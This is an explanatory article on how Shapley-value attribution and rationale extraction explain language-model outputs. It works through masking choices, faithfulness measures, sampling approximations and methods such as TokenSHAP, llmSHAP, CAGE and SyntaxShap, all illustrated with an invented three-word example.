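# Shapley-based attribution and rationale extraction as explanations of language model outputs

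## Two ways to say which input words mattered

Input attribution is the branch of explainable AI that studies which parts of a text led a language model to a particular output. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) describes some typical uses. A developer might want to know whether a false statement in a summary came from the source document, and a safety researcher might want to find the part of a prompt that triggered a harmful reply.

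Shapley-based methods use a formula from cooperative game theory to give every input word a number, called its attribution score. Rationale extraction picks out a small set of input words, called the rationale, and offers that set as the explanation. Here "rationale" means only this subset of the input, though the literature also uses the word in its everyday sense of a justification in prose. Both kinds of method often start by removing some words, running the model again, and measuring how the output changes.

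### From a prefix to one output

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example with a three-token vocabulary. After the prompt "The dog chased", the network computes a raw score, or logit, for each candidate: 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit (giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11) and divides each result by their sum, 11.22. "Cat" gets a probability of 0.659, "ball" 0.242 and "car" 0.099. The system then picks a token, either at random according to these probabilities or by choosing the most likely one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

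Because of this loop, "the output" can mean several things. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the question is which tokens made "noir" probable, a good share of the credit goes to "Le chien est", which the model has just produced. The answer should be "black" if the question is which word of the prompt led to "noir". Both answers are right for their own question. Nguyen measured the effect on 120 questions from a public question-answering dataset, using a gradient-based attribution method. When every earlier token could receive credit, the model's own tokens received 29% of it and the question received 25%. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such scores that the prompt hardly mattered. To avoid this mistake, Nguyen proposes stating five things along with any set of scores: the quantity being explained, what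 stays fixed, the target output, the generation process, and which features may receive credit.

In the simplest setting, a model predicts a single next word after a prefix it did not write, and every word of the prefix is eligible for credit. For example, after the prefix "Loud dogs often", a model might give "bark" a probability of 0.62. We assume each word is one token. The example and its numbers are invented, but the wording is similar to an illustration of the method in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021).

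### Taking words away

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines tokens as influential if removing them would substantially change what the model generates. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) trace this idea to John Stuart Mill's "method of difference" and to what psychologists call a subtractive counterfactual, in which a person imagines that an event didn't happen and asks whether things would have turned out the same.

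With a neural network, the hard part is simulating the absence of a word, because most models require a complete input. Ways of doing this are called masking. The crudest is deletion, which turns "Loud dogs often" into "dogs often" and moves every later word one place forward. Replacement keeps the other words in place. For example, *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a special mask token. A method can also leave the text unchanged and hide the word from the model's attention, the mechanism by which each position draws information from others. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) does this because deletion would change token positions and require splitting the text into tokens again.

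Probably none of these is neutral. The work on prompt sensitivity presents its mask token as a baseline that cancels the word's meaning without making the input strange to the model, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. A masked-diffusion model learns by filling in masked tokens at every position, so it has learned to treat the mask token as "no information here". An ordinary left-to-right model has had no such training, and the usual stand-ins, such as padding tokens, are out-of-distribution inputs, unlike anything it was trained on. A drop in probability may then reflect the oddness of the input as well as the loss of the word. This becomes a serious problem when masking is also used to test the explanation.

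Once the form of masking is fixed, a method can run the model on any selection of the words. Game theorists call such a selection a coalition, by analogy with employees who work together and earn a joint profit. The value function *v*(*S*) gives the profit of coalition *S*, which here is the probability the model assigns to "bark" given only the words in *S*.

| Words kept (*S*) | *v*(*S*) |
|---|---|
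| none | 0.02 |
| loud | 0.10 |
| dogs | 0.30 |
| often | 0.02 |
| loud, dogs | 0.60 |
| loud, often | 0.12 |
| dogs, often | 0.34 |
| loud, dogs, often | 0.62 |

"Dogs" alone raises the probability by 0.28 and "loud" alone raises it by 0.08, but together they raise it by 0.58, more than the sum of 0.36. "Often" has no effect alone and adds between 0.02 and 0.04 when combined with other words.

In this example, we count "bark" as the model's prediction when its probability exceeds 0.5. (In practice, the prediction is usually the most likely word, whose probability can be much lower than 0.5. Using a threshold avoids having to list the probabilities of all the other words.) Only two coalitions meet this threshold, {loud, dogs} and the full prefix.

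Three words make eight coalitions, and *n* words make 2 to the power *n*. A sentence of twenty words has more than a million. Nobody can take in a table of that size, so it has to be summarized.

### Three choices behind every removal method

Covert, Lundberg and Lee compared 26 explanation methods that their inventors had described very differently, and found that three choices define each one: how it removes features, which model behaviour it measures, and how it summarises the results. These choices can be combined freely. A feature is any piece of the input, which for a language model is a word or token.

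Under Covert and colleagues' formal condition for removal, the result for a coalition may depend only on the features in it, so a removed feature leaves no trace of what it was. Blurring part of an image fails this condition because a large shape survives the blur. Deleting a word meets it, as does replacing every removed word with the same token. A more elaborate method fills the gap with many different words in turn and averages the results, so the choice of where those words come from matters. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish an average that ignores the words still present from one that takes them into account. To fill the gap before "dogs often", the first would try any word that appears in ordinary text, while the second would favour words that plausibly come before "dogs often", such as "stray" or "small". The two averages agree in general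 only if the features are statistically independent, and the words in a sentence are not.

Covert and colleagues lean towards the average that respects context, because it is the only form of removal consistent with the ordinary rules of probability. They concede that it can make a feature look important even when the model doesn't use it, so someone studying how the model itself works may prefer a different form of removal. Sarpong and Commey think the choice of value function is often the most consequential decision in Shapley-based attribution, and a source of much later disagreement over results.

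The simplest behaviour to measure is the probability of the original output. *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024), a Shapley-style method that also uses the grammar of the sentence, measures this for the next token. Other methods use the logarithm of the probability, which can change which of two gains is larger. Adding "loud" to an empty prefix raises the probability of "bark" from 0.02 to 0.10, while adding it to "dogs" raises it from 0.30 to 0.60. In plain probability, the gain beside "dogs" is larger (0.30 against 0.08). On a logarithmic scale, the gain from the empty prefix is larger (1.61 against 0.69 in natural logarithms), because the probability increases fivefold there and only doubles beside "dogs". A method can also measure how far the model is from the *correct* answer, but then it explains the model's accuracy, and a word that pushed the model into a mistake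 counts against the result instead of towards it.

The two families differ in how they summarize the table. The easiest way to score a word is to remove it from the full prefix and record the drop in probability, which gives 0.28 for "loud", 0.50 for "dogs" and 0.02 for "often". Another is to add the word to an empty prefix and record the rise, which gives 0.08, 0.28 and 0. Both methods use one comparison per word and ignore the rest of the table. Their scores also do not sum to the total effect of the words. The full prefix raises the probability by 0.60 over the empty one, but the drops sum to 0.80 and the rises to 0.36. The Shapley value avoids both faults by averaging a word's effect over all the orders in which the words could be added.

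Rationale methods look instead for a high-value subset, a small coalition on which *v* is still high. Covert and colleagues found three versions of that aim in the literature, and the invented table shows how they can part ways:

- Find the smallest set that reaches a required value. With "bark" needing more than 0.5, the answer is {loud, dogs}. Vafa and colleagues work in this way, except that their requirement is that the model's likeliest word stay the same.
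- Find the best set of a given size. For two words this is again {loud, dogs}. For one word it is {dogs}, although "dogs" alone, at 0.30, does not produce the prediction.
- Subtract a penalty for every word kept and take the set with the best balance. A penalty of 0.10 per word favours {loud, dogs}, with 0.40 left after the deduction. At 0.35 per word even that set falls below zero, and the winner is the empty set, which explains nothing.

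Vafa and colleagues defend their stricter rule by pointing out that empty rationales of that last kind occur in practice. All three versions also take a lot of computation to solve exactly, because in principle this means going through the exponentially long table. Practical methods therefore use approximations, such as building the set one word at a time.

The two families therefore differ less than their outputs suggest. Covert and colleagues describe a selected subset as a coarse attribution in which every feature scores either one or zero. Researchers also routinely convert scores into subsets. The most common method, according to *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022), is to rank the words by score and keep the top *k* per cent as the rationale. With the scores from removing one word at a time, keeping the top two words gives "dogs" and "loud", the same pair that the search for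 the smallest set found.

### What makes such an explanation a good one

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers should separate two properties they often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relied on, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when, for example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning.

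In the invented example, most English speakers asked to mark the words that point to "bark" would mark "loud" and "dogs", even without seeing the table. If another model gave 0.60 for {dogs, often} and only 0.31 for {loud, dogs}, the marked words would be just as plausible but would describe that model poorly. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgement as a test of faithfulness because people who could recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies the model, so the two will always disagree on some input, and the useful question is whether the explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

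Two measures from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the supporting words or sentences, have become standard attempts to put numbers on that degree. In the notation of the table they are:

sufficiency of *S* = *v*(all words) − *v*(*S*)

comprehensiveness of *S* = *v*(all words) − *v*(all words except those in *S*)

Sufficiency is the drop in probability when the model is given only the chosen words, so a low number is good, despite the name. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the chosen words are removed, so a high number is good. For {loud, dogs}, the sufficiency is 0.62 − 0.60 = 0.02. Removing both words leaves only "often", so the comprehensiveness is 0.62 − 0.02 = 0.60. The pair does very well on both measures. Vafa and colleagues call a rationale "sufficient" if the model makes the same prediction from the rationale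 alone, and the pair also meets this yes-or-no condition.

"Dogs" by itself has a good comprehensiveness of 0.50, because the model has little confidence left in its prediction without the word, but a poor sufficiency of 0.32. Either measure can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after losing the words. DeYoung and colleagues remark that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that those words were the reason for its prediction.

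Neither measure penalises length. The entire prefix, used as a rationale, has a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.60. Both scores are at least as good as those of {loud, dogs}, but the entire prefix does not show which words mattered. Comparisons therefore have to use rationales with the same number of words. When DeYoung and colleagues test a method that scores words, they keep as many of its top-scoring words as human annotators marked on average in the same dataset.

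## Shapley values for generated text

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing a group's joint profit among its members. To apply the rule to a prefix, we start with no words and add them one at a time until the prefix is complete. Adding a word changes *v*, and the word's Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order.

"Loud dogs often" has six orders. In each one, the words change the probability of "bark" by these amounts:

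| Order of arrival | loud | dogs | often |
|---|---|---|---|
| loud, dogs, often | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| loud, often, dogs | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| dogs, loud, often | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| dogs, often, loud | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| often, loud, dogs | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| often, dogs, loud | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.00 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.187 | 0.397 | 0.017 |

Every order starts at 0.02 and ends at 0.62, so each row sums to 0.60. The averages also sum to 0.60, apart from rounding. "Loud" and "dogs" together raise the probability by 0.22 more than the sum of their separate effects. The Shapley value gives half of that surplus to each word.

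The usual formula groups the orders by which words have already arrived. For a prefix *N* with *n* words, the Shapley value of word *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every coalition *S* that leaves out word *i*, and |*S*| is the number of words in *S*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before *i*. With three words, that share is 1/3 when *S* is empty, 1/6 for each single word, and 1/3 when *S* contains both other words. For "loud" this gives 0.08/3 + 0.30/6 + 0.10/6 + 0.28/3 = 0.187, as in the table.

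### The four axioms

Shapley derived the formula from a few conditions that a fair division should meet. The standard list today has four:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the total effect of the words. In symbols, Σ φ(*i*) = *v*(*N*) − *v*(∅), where ∅ is the empty prefix.
- Symmetry: two words that always have the same effect get the same score. If *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) = *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) for every *S* without *i* and *j*, then φ(*i*) = φ(*j*).
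- Nullity: a word that never changes anything gets zero. If *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) = *v*(*S*) for every *S* without *i*, then φ(*i*) = 0.
- Additivity: if the quantity being explained is the sum of two others, so are the scores. For value functions *v* and *w*, φ(*i*; *v* + *w*) = φ(*i*; *v*) + φ(*i*; *w*).

No other formula satisfies all four. The axioms take *v* as given, however, and offer no help in choosing it.

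*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) applied the formula to financial text. In one example, a classifier reads "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace" and gives the technology sector a probability of 0.56. Without "AI" the probability is 0.05, without "lending" it is 0.82, and without either it is 0.24. "AI" adds 0.58 if it is added first and 0.51 if it is added second, for a score of 0.545. "Lending" scores −0.225. The two scores sum to 0.32, which is the rise from 0.24 to 0.56. For the finance sector, the scores are −0.31 for "AI" and 0.48 for "lending". By additivity, subtracting the finance scores from the technology scores explains why the classifier gives technology a higher probability than finance. "AI" widens the gap by 0.855 and "lending" narrows it by 0.705.

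Chen and Guo also prove that the scores meet some expectations from finance. For instance, if one word gives at least as high an output as another in every context, it must get at least as high a score. In a sentence about a company's earnings, "strong" scored 0.95 on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, and "stable" in the same position scored 0.57.

These results are theorems about the arithmetic, so intuitive examples illustrate them but add no evidence. Some of the paper's interpretations also go further than the theorems allow. In a sentence about Tesla, "gross margin" scored 0.12 and "earnings" 0.04, which Chen and Guo attribute to Tesla's heavy investment depressing its earnings. The scores show that "gross margin" affected the sentiment model's output more than "earnings" did, but they can't show that Tesla's finances are the reason.

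The scores are more convincing as a way to diagnose errors. The same sector classifier gave a hedge fund's description a 64% probability of belonging to technology and a 14% probability of belonging to finance. The phrase "artificial intelligence and machine learning" scored 0.50 towards technology, while "quantitative investment management" scored 0.11 towards finance and "trading strategies" 0.06. Chen and Guo concluded that the classifier was insensitive to some financial terms and might need more training on those terms.

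### Approximating the average

The formula uses every coalition, so computing exact scores for a twenty-word prefix takes over a million runs of the model. The simplest shortcut is permutation sampling, which averages each word's contribution over a random sample of orders. Averaging over the order "loud, dogs, often" and its reverse gives 0.18, 0.41 and 0.01, fairly close to the exact scores. The estimates still sum to 0.60 because the contributions in each order do. A hundred random orders of a twenty-word prefix need at most 1,902 runs, nineteen for the partial prefixes in each order and one each for the empty and full prefixes.

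KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, uses linear regression instead. It looks for a simple additive model, in which *v*(*S*) equals a constant plus the scores of the words in *S*, and fits it to the measured values by weighted least squares. The weight of a coalition is

(*n* − 1) / [ *C* × |*S*| × (*n* − |*S*|) ]

where *C* is the number of coalitions of that size. Very small and very large coalitions count most. With ten words, a one-word coalition has a weight of 0.1, about 70 times that of a five-word coalition. The empty and full prefixes have infinite weight, so the fit must match them exactly, and this enforces efficiency.

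For "Loud dogs often" the other six coalitions have equal weight, and the regression can be solved by first averaging, for each word, the rise from adding it to an empty prefix and the drop from removing it from the full one. This gives 0.18, 0.39 and 0.01, which sum to 0.58. Sharing the missing 0.02 equally among the words gives the exact Shapley values, 0.187, 0.397 and 0.017. With longer inputs, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of coalitions, so the result is an estimate.

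*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reported that penalised regression estimated Shapley values much more accurately than permutation sampling in tests on two decision trees, one of which used only 3 of its 100 features. Lundberg and Lee attribute the advantage to estimating all the scores jointly. Neither test involved a language model, and permutation sampling remains common for text.

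### Turning text into a number

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which shrinks quickly as the passage gets longer. If a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.00003. The logarithm is more convenient because it turns the product into a sum. Since Shapley values are additive, a word's score for the passage is then the sum of its scores for the individual tokens.

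Many commercial interfaces return text without probabilities. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) handles this by defining *v* as the similarity between the model's response to the full prompt and its response to a prompt with some words missing. The measure is the cosine similarity of TF-IDF vectors, which compares the words in the two responses and gives rare words more weight. Paraphrasing a response therefore lowers the similarity even if the meaning is the same, while adding only the word "not" barely changes it. Comparing sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning produced by another model, reduces the first problem but makes the scores depend on that model.

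A third option is to score the response against a known answer. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, note that users of a closed model can check whether its answer is correct or have another model rate it, while users of an open model can also see the probability of the correct token. They used that probability to study how instructions and worked examples affect performance on the query "3+2=". The prompt could include one of seven instructions or none, and any combination of ten worked examples, half of them wrong. This makes 8,192 prompts, few enough to run all of them on two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B.

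Wrong examples hurt both models, but correct ones did not always help. Regressions that gave each prompt component a separate effect explained 72% and 77% of the variation in the two models' performance. The remaining variation includes effects that depend on combinations of components, which a single score per component can't show. Lauziere and colleagues also had to adjust the standard Shapley formula because it averages over coalitions that contain two alternative instructions, which never appear together.

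### When the model's answers vary

The formula assumes that *v*(*S*) is a fixed number. When a model samples its tokens, the same shortened prompt can produce a different response, and a different *v*(*S*), each time. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) analyzes how this affects the axioms.

Efficiency is the first property to fail. When all the scores are summed, the value of each partial coalition is added in some places and subtracted in others, and these terms normally cancel. They no longer cancel if the model is rerun each time a value is needed. Suppose *v*({dogs}) is 0.30 everywhere except in the score for "loud", where a new run gives 0.36. The score for "loud" then falls by 0.01, and the total is 0.59 instead of 0.60.

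Naudot and colleagues compare four variants. The first computes the full Shapley formula with fresh runs. The second, which they call cached, runs each coalition once and reuses the result. The sliding-window variant computes Shapley values among a few neighbouring features at a time, always keeping everything outside the window, and averages each feature's scores over the windows that contain it. The last variant removes one feature at a time. The call counts follow from their formulas:

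| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Nullity | Model calls for 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, fresh runs | no | yes | yes | 10,240 |
| Full, cached | yes | yes | yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of three | no | no | yes | about 64 |
| Leave one out | no | yes | yes | 11 |

They leave additivity out of the analysis because they never combine value functions.

An example with a two-word window shows why the variants that need less computation lose the efficiency property. The first window compares "loud" and "dogs" while keeping "often", and gives them 0.19 and 0.41. The second compares "dogs" and "often" while keeping "loud", and gives them 0.50 and 0.02. Averaging the two scores for "dogs" gives final scores of 0.19, 0.455 and 0.02, which sum to 0.665. "Dogs" is never scored with both neighbours removed, so the method misses some of the cases in which the word has less effect.

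The "yes" entries for the fresh-run variant are weaker guarantees than they appear. Nullity guarantees a word a score of zero only if every *measured* difference is zero, and Naudot and colleagues say they do not claim this is likely in practice. When responses are random, a word with no real effect will usually show small differences by chance and get a small nonzero score.

Caching restores the axioms by treating one random response per coalition as that coalition's true value, and Naudot and colleagues warn that users may then think the model is less random than it is. Averaging several responses per coalition reduces the noise, but it does not restore efficiency if a new average is computed each time the coalition is used. Computing one average per coalition and reusing it would reduce the noise and restore efficiency, but it would take more computation.

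To see how much the choice matters, Naudot and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini lists of symptoms, asked for the likely disease, and treated each symptom as a feature. They measured how closely each variant's scores matched those of the fresh-run variant. Across different numbers of symptoms, the cached scores matched most consistently, followed by the sliding window and then leave-one-out. However, the fresh-run scores were a single noisy estimate, so the comparison measures only agreement with that estimate.

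Another way to deal with randomness is to repeat the whole computation and average the results. Chen and Guo did this with Silicon Valley Bank's annual report for 2022, the year before the bank collapsed. They asked ChatGPT-5.2 to rate the risk it described from 0 to 10, and treated each of the report's six risk headings as one feature. They averaged the Shapley values over 30 runs, which by additivity gives the Shapley values of the average rating. The mean rating was 10.0, of which credit risks contributed 4.04 (95% confidence interval 3.92 to 4.15), market and liquidity risks 2.75, and general risk factors only 0.22.

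Chen and Guo take these results as a sign that the method captured the causes of the collapse. The narrow intervals show that 30 runs were enough to control the noise, but the interest-rate and liquidity problems that brought the bank down belong mainly under the second heading, not the first. ChatGPT-5.2 also dates from well after the collapse and may have identified the bank. If it did, its rating reflects hindsight as well as the text.

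### Cheaper estimates and larger units

Six headings make 64 coalitions, but a prompt of a few hundred words makes too many to run them all. TokenSHAP always runs the prompts that lack exactly one token and adds a random sample of other coalitions. A token's score is the average similarity of the responses when the prompt includes the token, minus the average when it does not.

This difference of averages is the Banzhaf value, not the Shapley value, because it leaves out the weights in the Shapley formula. Counting all eight coalitions of "Loud dogs often" equally gives 0.19, 0.40 and 0.02. These numbers are close to the Shapley values but sum to 0.61, since the Banzhaf value does not satisfy efficiency.

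The difference is larger with few samples. With only the three leave-one-out prompts, "often" would score −0.37 before normalisation, although removing it hardly changes the output. The two prompts that include "often" each lack "loud" or "dogs", which lowers their values and therefore the score for "often". The ranking of the words stays the same, but the sign and size of each score mean little.

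Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested TokenSHAP by inserting random words into prompts from a public instruction dataset. A good method should give these words lower scores than the original ones. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP and 0.019 when a language model estimated the importance of each word directly. Random scores produced a gap of 0.017, though their expected gap is zero. If chance can produce a gap about half as large as TokenSHAP's, the test is weak evidence that the method works.

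*TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) is designed for prompts with thousands of tokens, such as a question followed by ten retrieved passages. It first scores whole passages, then divides only those that pass a threshold into sentences and finally into words. The words of an unimportant passage always enter a coalition together, which removes most of the coalitions. MExGen, another method for generated text, also starts with large units and refines them. SyntaxShap also restricts coalitions, but it uses grammar.

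Another problem with free-form answers is that nobody can list all the possible ones in advance. Enouen and colleagues address this by adapting a method from voting theory. They add the passages in random order and have the model answer after each addition. When the answer changes, the passage just added gets a point towards the new answer. A passage's score is its average number of points over many orders.

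In the running example, where the model predicts "bark" if its probability is above 0.5, this method credits whichever of "loud" and "dogs" is added second. Each scores 0.5, and "often" scores 0. The scores do not reflect the larger effect of "dogs" on the probability, because only a change in the prediction counts. A passage also loses no points for moving the model away from an answer, so the scores do not have to sum to the total effect.

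Most of the remaining speedup comes from avoiding repeated work. When given a shortened prompt, the model often repeats an earlier answer. The method therefore stores earlier answers and checks in a single pass whether the model would give one of them for the new prompt, a technique called speculative decoding. It generates a new answer token by token only if the check fails. With 100 random orders and ten passages, standard Shapley estimation took 12 to 20 hours per question on one graphics processor, while TextGenSHAP took about an hour or less. With ten orders, the time for the larger of two models fell from about two hours to five minutes. For a model that reads each passage separately, computing passage scores took less than ten seconds.

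Enouen and colleagues then used the scores to re-rank passages from a search system. They measured each ranking by the area under a recall curve, which is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top. On the Natural Questions dataset, re-ranking raised the area from 84.23 to 88.53, although ranking by the model's attention weights did almost as well at 88.35. On MIRACL, a dataset with sparser labels, the Shapley ranking lowered it from 80.18 to 77.33. Enouen and colleagues attribute the drop to missing labels, and when they added labels generated by a model, re-ranking raised the area from 84.53 to 86.43. A Banzhaf version that kept each passage with a probability of 10% improved on the original ranking in every case, which suggests that the Shapley weights were not essential for the task.

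TokenShapley, by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), avoids sampling by replacing the language model with a simpler predictor. The aim is to find the tokens in the source text that support a given response token, such as a year or a name. The method stores an entry for each source token, containing the token and a numerical representation of the words before it. To predict the response token, it finds the entry whose preceding words most resemble the question and the response so far. The value *v*(*S*) is 1 if the best-matching entry in *S* contains the response token, and 0 otherwise. For predictors of this kind, an algorithm can compute exact Shapley values without evaluating every coalition, in time proportional to the length of the source text in the simplest case.

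The scores are therefore exact for the simple predictor but not for the language model, which never runs on a shortened prompt. Only tokens identical to the response token can receive positive credit. The prompt "Loud dogs often" does not contain "bark", so every word in it would score zero.

The method does best when answers copy the source. On QuoteSum, a dataset in which people marked the passage behind each short answer, it identified the right passage 92.5% of the time with Llama-3-8B, against 83.9% for a method that compares the model's internal representations. On Natural Questions, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.417. ContextCite, which removes random sets of sentences and fits a linear model to the effects, scored 0.412.

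TokenShapley did worse than ContextCite, however, in the one test that measured the effect on the language model itself. Xiao and colleagues removed the sentences each method scored highest from news articles and measured the fall in the log-probability of the model's summary. With Llama-3-8B, it fell by 1.01 for TokenShapley and 1.38 for the stronger version of ContextCite. ContextCite has an advantage because it optimises this measure directly, but the result is consistent with the concern that finding matching text differs from finding what the model used.

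### Passing credit through earlier output

In a long response, part of the credit for each token goes to the model's earlier output. Most methods score the prompt separately for each output token, discard the earlier output's share, and add up the rest. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a framework that passes that share back to the prompt instead.

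CAGE uses any attribution method to score all the earlier text for each generated token or sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that they sum to 1. These scores become the weights of a graph whose links run from earlier text to later text. To explain one output, CAGE follows the links backwards, multiplying the weights along each path, until all the credit has reached the prompt. If the matrix *A* holds the weights and *I* is the identity matrix, the total over all paths is *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹.

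Suppose the model continues "Loud dogs often" with "bark loudly". The Shapley values for "bark", scaled to sum to 1, are 0.31 for "loud", 0.66 for "dogs" and 0.03 for "often". Let the shares for "loudly" be 0.20 for "loud", 0.10 for "dogs", 0 for "often" and 0.70 for "bark". If we discarded the share for "bark", "loud" would appear twice as important as "dogs". CAGE divides the 0.70 among the prompt words in the same proportions as the credit for "bark". The final shares for "loudly" are about 0.42 for "loud", 0.56 for "dogs" and 0.02 for "often", so "dogs" gets more credit than "loud".

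Walker and Ewetz tested the idea with five base methods, none of them based on Shapley values, on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test used arithmetic word problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, and scored how many of the relevant sentences received a roughly equal share of the credit. CAGE improved this score in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. For example, it rose from 0.26 to 0.44 with Llama 3 8B and a method that removes one sentence at a time. The score assumes that a model should rely equally on every relevant sentence, but the model may not solve the problem that way.

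Their second test, which does not need that assumption, removes prompt sentences in order of credit and tracks how quickly the probability of the original output falls. CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, across three datasets, four models and two versions of the measure. The average improvements were between 11% and 16%, though some individual improvements were negligible, such as a change from 0.185 to 0.184.

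These gains come with a loss of information. After scaling, a score shows a share of the credit rather than a change in probability, and a sentence that made the output less likely looks the same as one that had no effect. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping the negative scores and skipping the scaling, but in some cases the scores then grew out of control as they passed through the graph, and positive and negative credit cancelled out on important sentences.

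## SyntaxShap: using the dependency tree to limit word groups

Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP reduce computation by measuring a random selection of coalitions. SyntaxShap uses grammar to select them. It finds each word's depth in the sentence's dependency tree, then builds coalitions from the top down. Amara and colleagues reason that a language model's next-word predictions depend on syntax, so explanations of them should account for it.

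### Dependency parsing

A dependency parse links pairs of words in a sentence. In each pair, one word is the head and the other is a dependent that modifies or completes it. In "Book me the morning flight", an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the verb "book" is the head of "me" and "flight", and "flight" is the head of "the" and "morning". The links form a tree if only one word, the root, has no head, every other word has exactly one head, and exactly one path leads from the root to each word.

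A word's tree level is its depth, counting the root as level 1. "Book" is at level 1, "me" and "flight" are at level 2, and "the" and "morning" are at level 3.

One common type of parser builds the tree in a single pass from left to right. It keeps a stack of words that still need a head, with an artificial root marker at the bottom. At each step a trained classifier chooses one of three actions: move the next word onto the stack, make the top word the head of the word beneath it, or make the word beneath the head of the top word. A word leaves the stack when it gets a head. For "Loud dogs often", the steps could be:

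| Stack before the step | Action |
|---|---|
| marker | add "loud" |
| marker, loud | add "dogs" |
| marker, loud, dogs | make "dogs" the head of "loud" |
| marker, dogs | add "often" |
| marker, dogs, often | make "dogs" the head of "often" |
| marker, dogs | make "dogs" the root |

"Dogs" is at level 1 and the other two words are at level 2. The simplest version of this parser cannot undo an action, so one wrong action produces a wrong tree. The classifier is trained on treebanks, which are collections of sentences with trees that people drew or corrected.

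### From the tree to a score

SyntaxShap first parses the input into a dependency tree and records each word's level. It then lists the allowed coalitions. An allowed coalition at level *l* contains all the words above that level, any subset of the words at that level, and no words below it. For "Loud dogs often", the allowed coalitions are the empty one, {dogs}, {loud, dogs}, {dogs, often} and the full prefix. The coalitions {loud}, {often} and {loud, often} are not allowed because they lack the root, "dogs".

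To score a word at level *l*, the method takes the allowed coalitions from all the levels above, including the empty one, and those from level *l* that leave the word out. It adds the word to each of them and averages the changes:

φ(*i*) = (1 / *N*ₗ) × Σ [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

As before, *v* is the probability of the original prediction. To remove a word, the method sets its attention weight to zero. *N*ₗ is the number of coalitions in the average, and it is the same for every word at a level. If level *p* has *n*ₚ words, then

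*N*ₗ = 1 + Σ (2^*n*ₚ − 1) + (2^(*n*ₗ − 1) − 1)

where the sum runs over the levels above *l*. The 1 stands for the empty coalition. Each level above contributes 2^*n*ₚ − 1 coalitions, because its empty subset only repeats a coalition from the level before. The last term counts the coalitions at the word's own level in the same way, without the word itself. In the running example *N*₁ is 1 and *N*₂ is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

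| Word | Coalitions it joins | Changes in *v* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | none | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| loud | none; dogs; dogs, often | 0.08, 0.30, 0.28 | 0.22 |
| often | none; dogs; loud, dogs | 0.00, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.02 |

The ranking is the same as with Shapley values, but "dogs" has fallen from 0.397 to 0.28 and "loud" has risen from 0.187 to 0.22.

The root's score is always based on a single comparison, *v*(root) − *v*(∅), so it contains no information about how the root interacts with the other words. It also depends heavily on the model's output when every word is hidden, an input about as far out of distribution as possible. If *v*(∅) were 0.10 instead of 0.02, the SyntaxShap score of "dogs" would fall by 0.08, to 0.20. Its Shapley value would fall by only 0.027, because the empty coalition has a third of the weight in the Shapley value.

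Amara and colleagues say that the method considers only allowed coalitions, but this is true only before the word joins the coalition. Adding "loud" to the empty coalition produces {loud}, which is not allowed. This happens more often in deeper trees. In "Book me the morning flight", "morning" joins six coalitions, including {book, me}. The result, "book me morning", skips the noun that "morning" modifies, so the restriction doesn't keep ungrammatical fragments out of the model's input.

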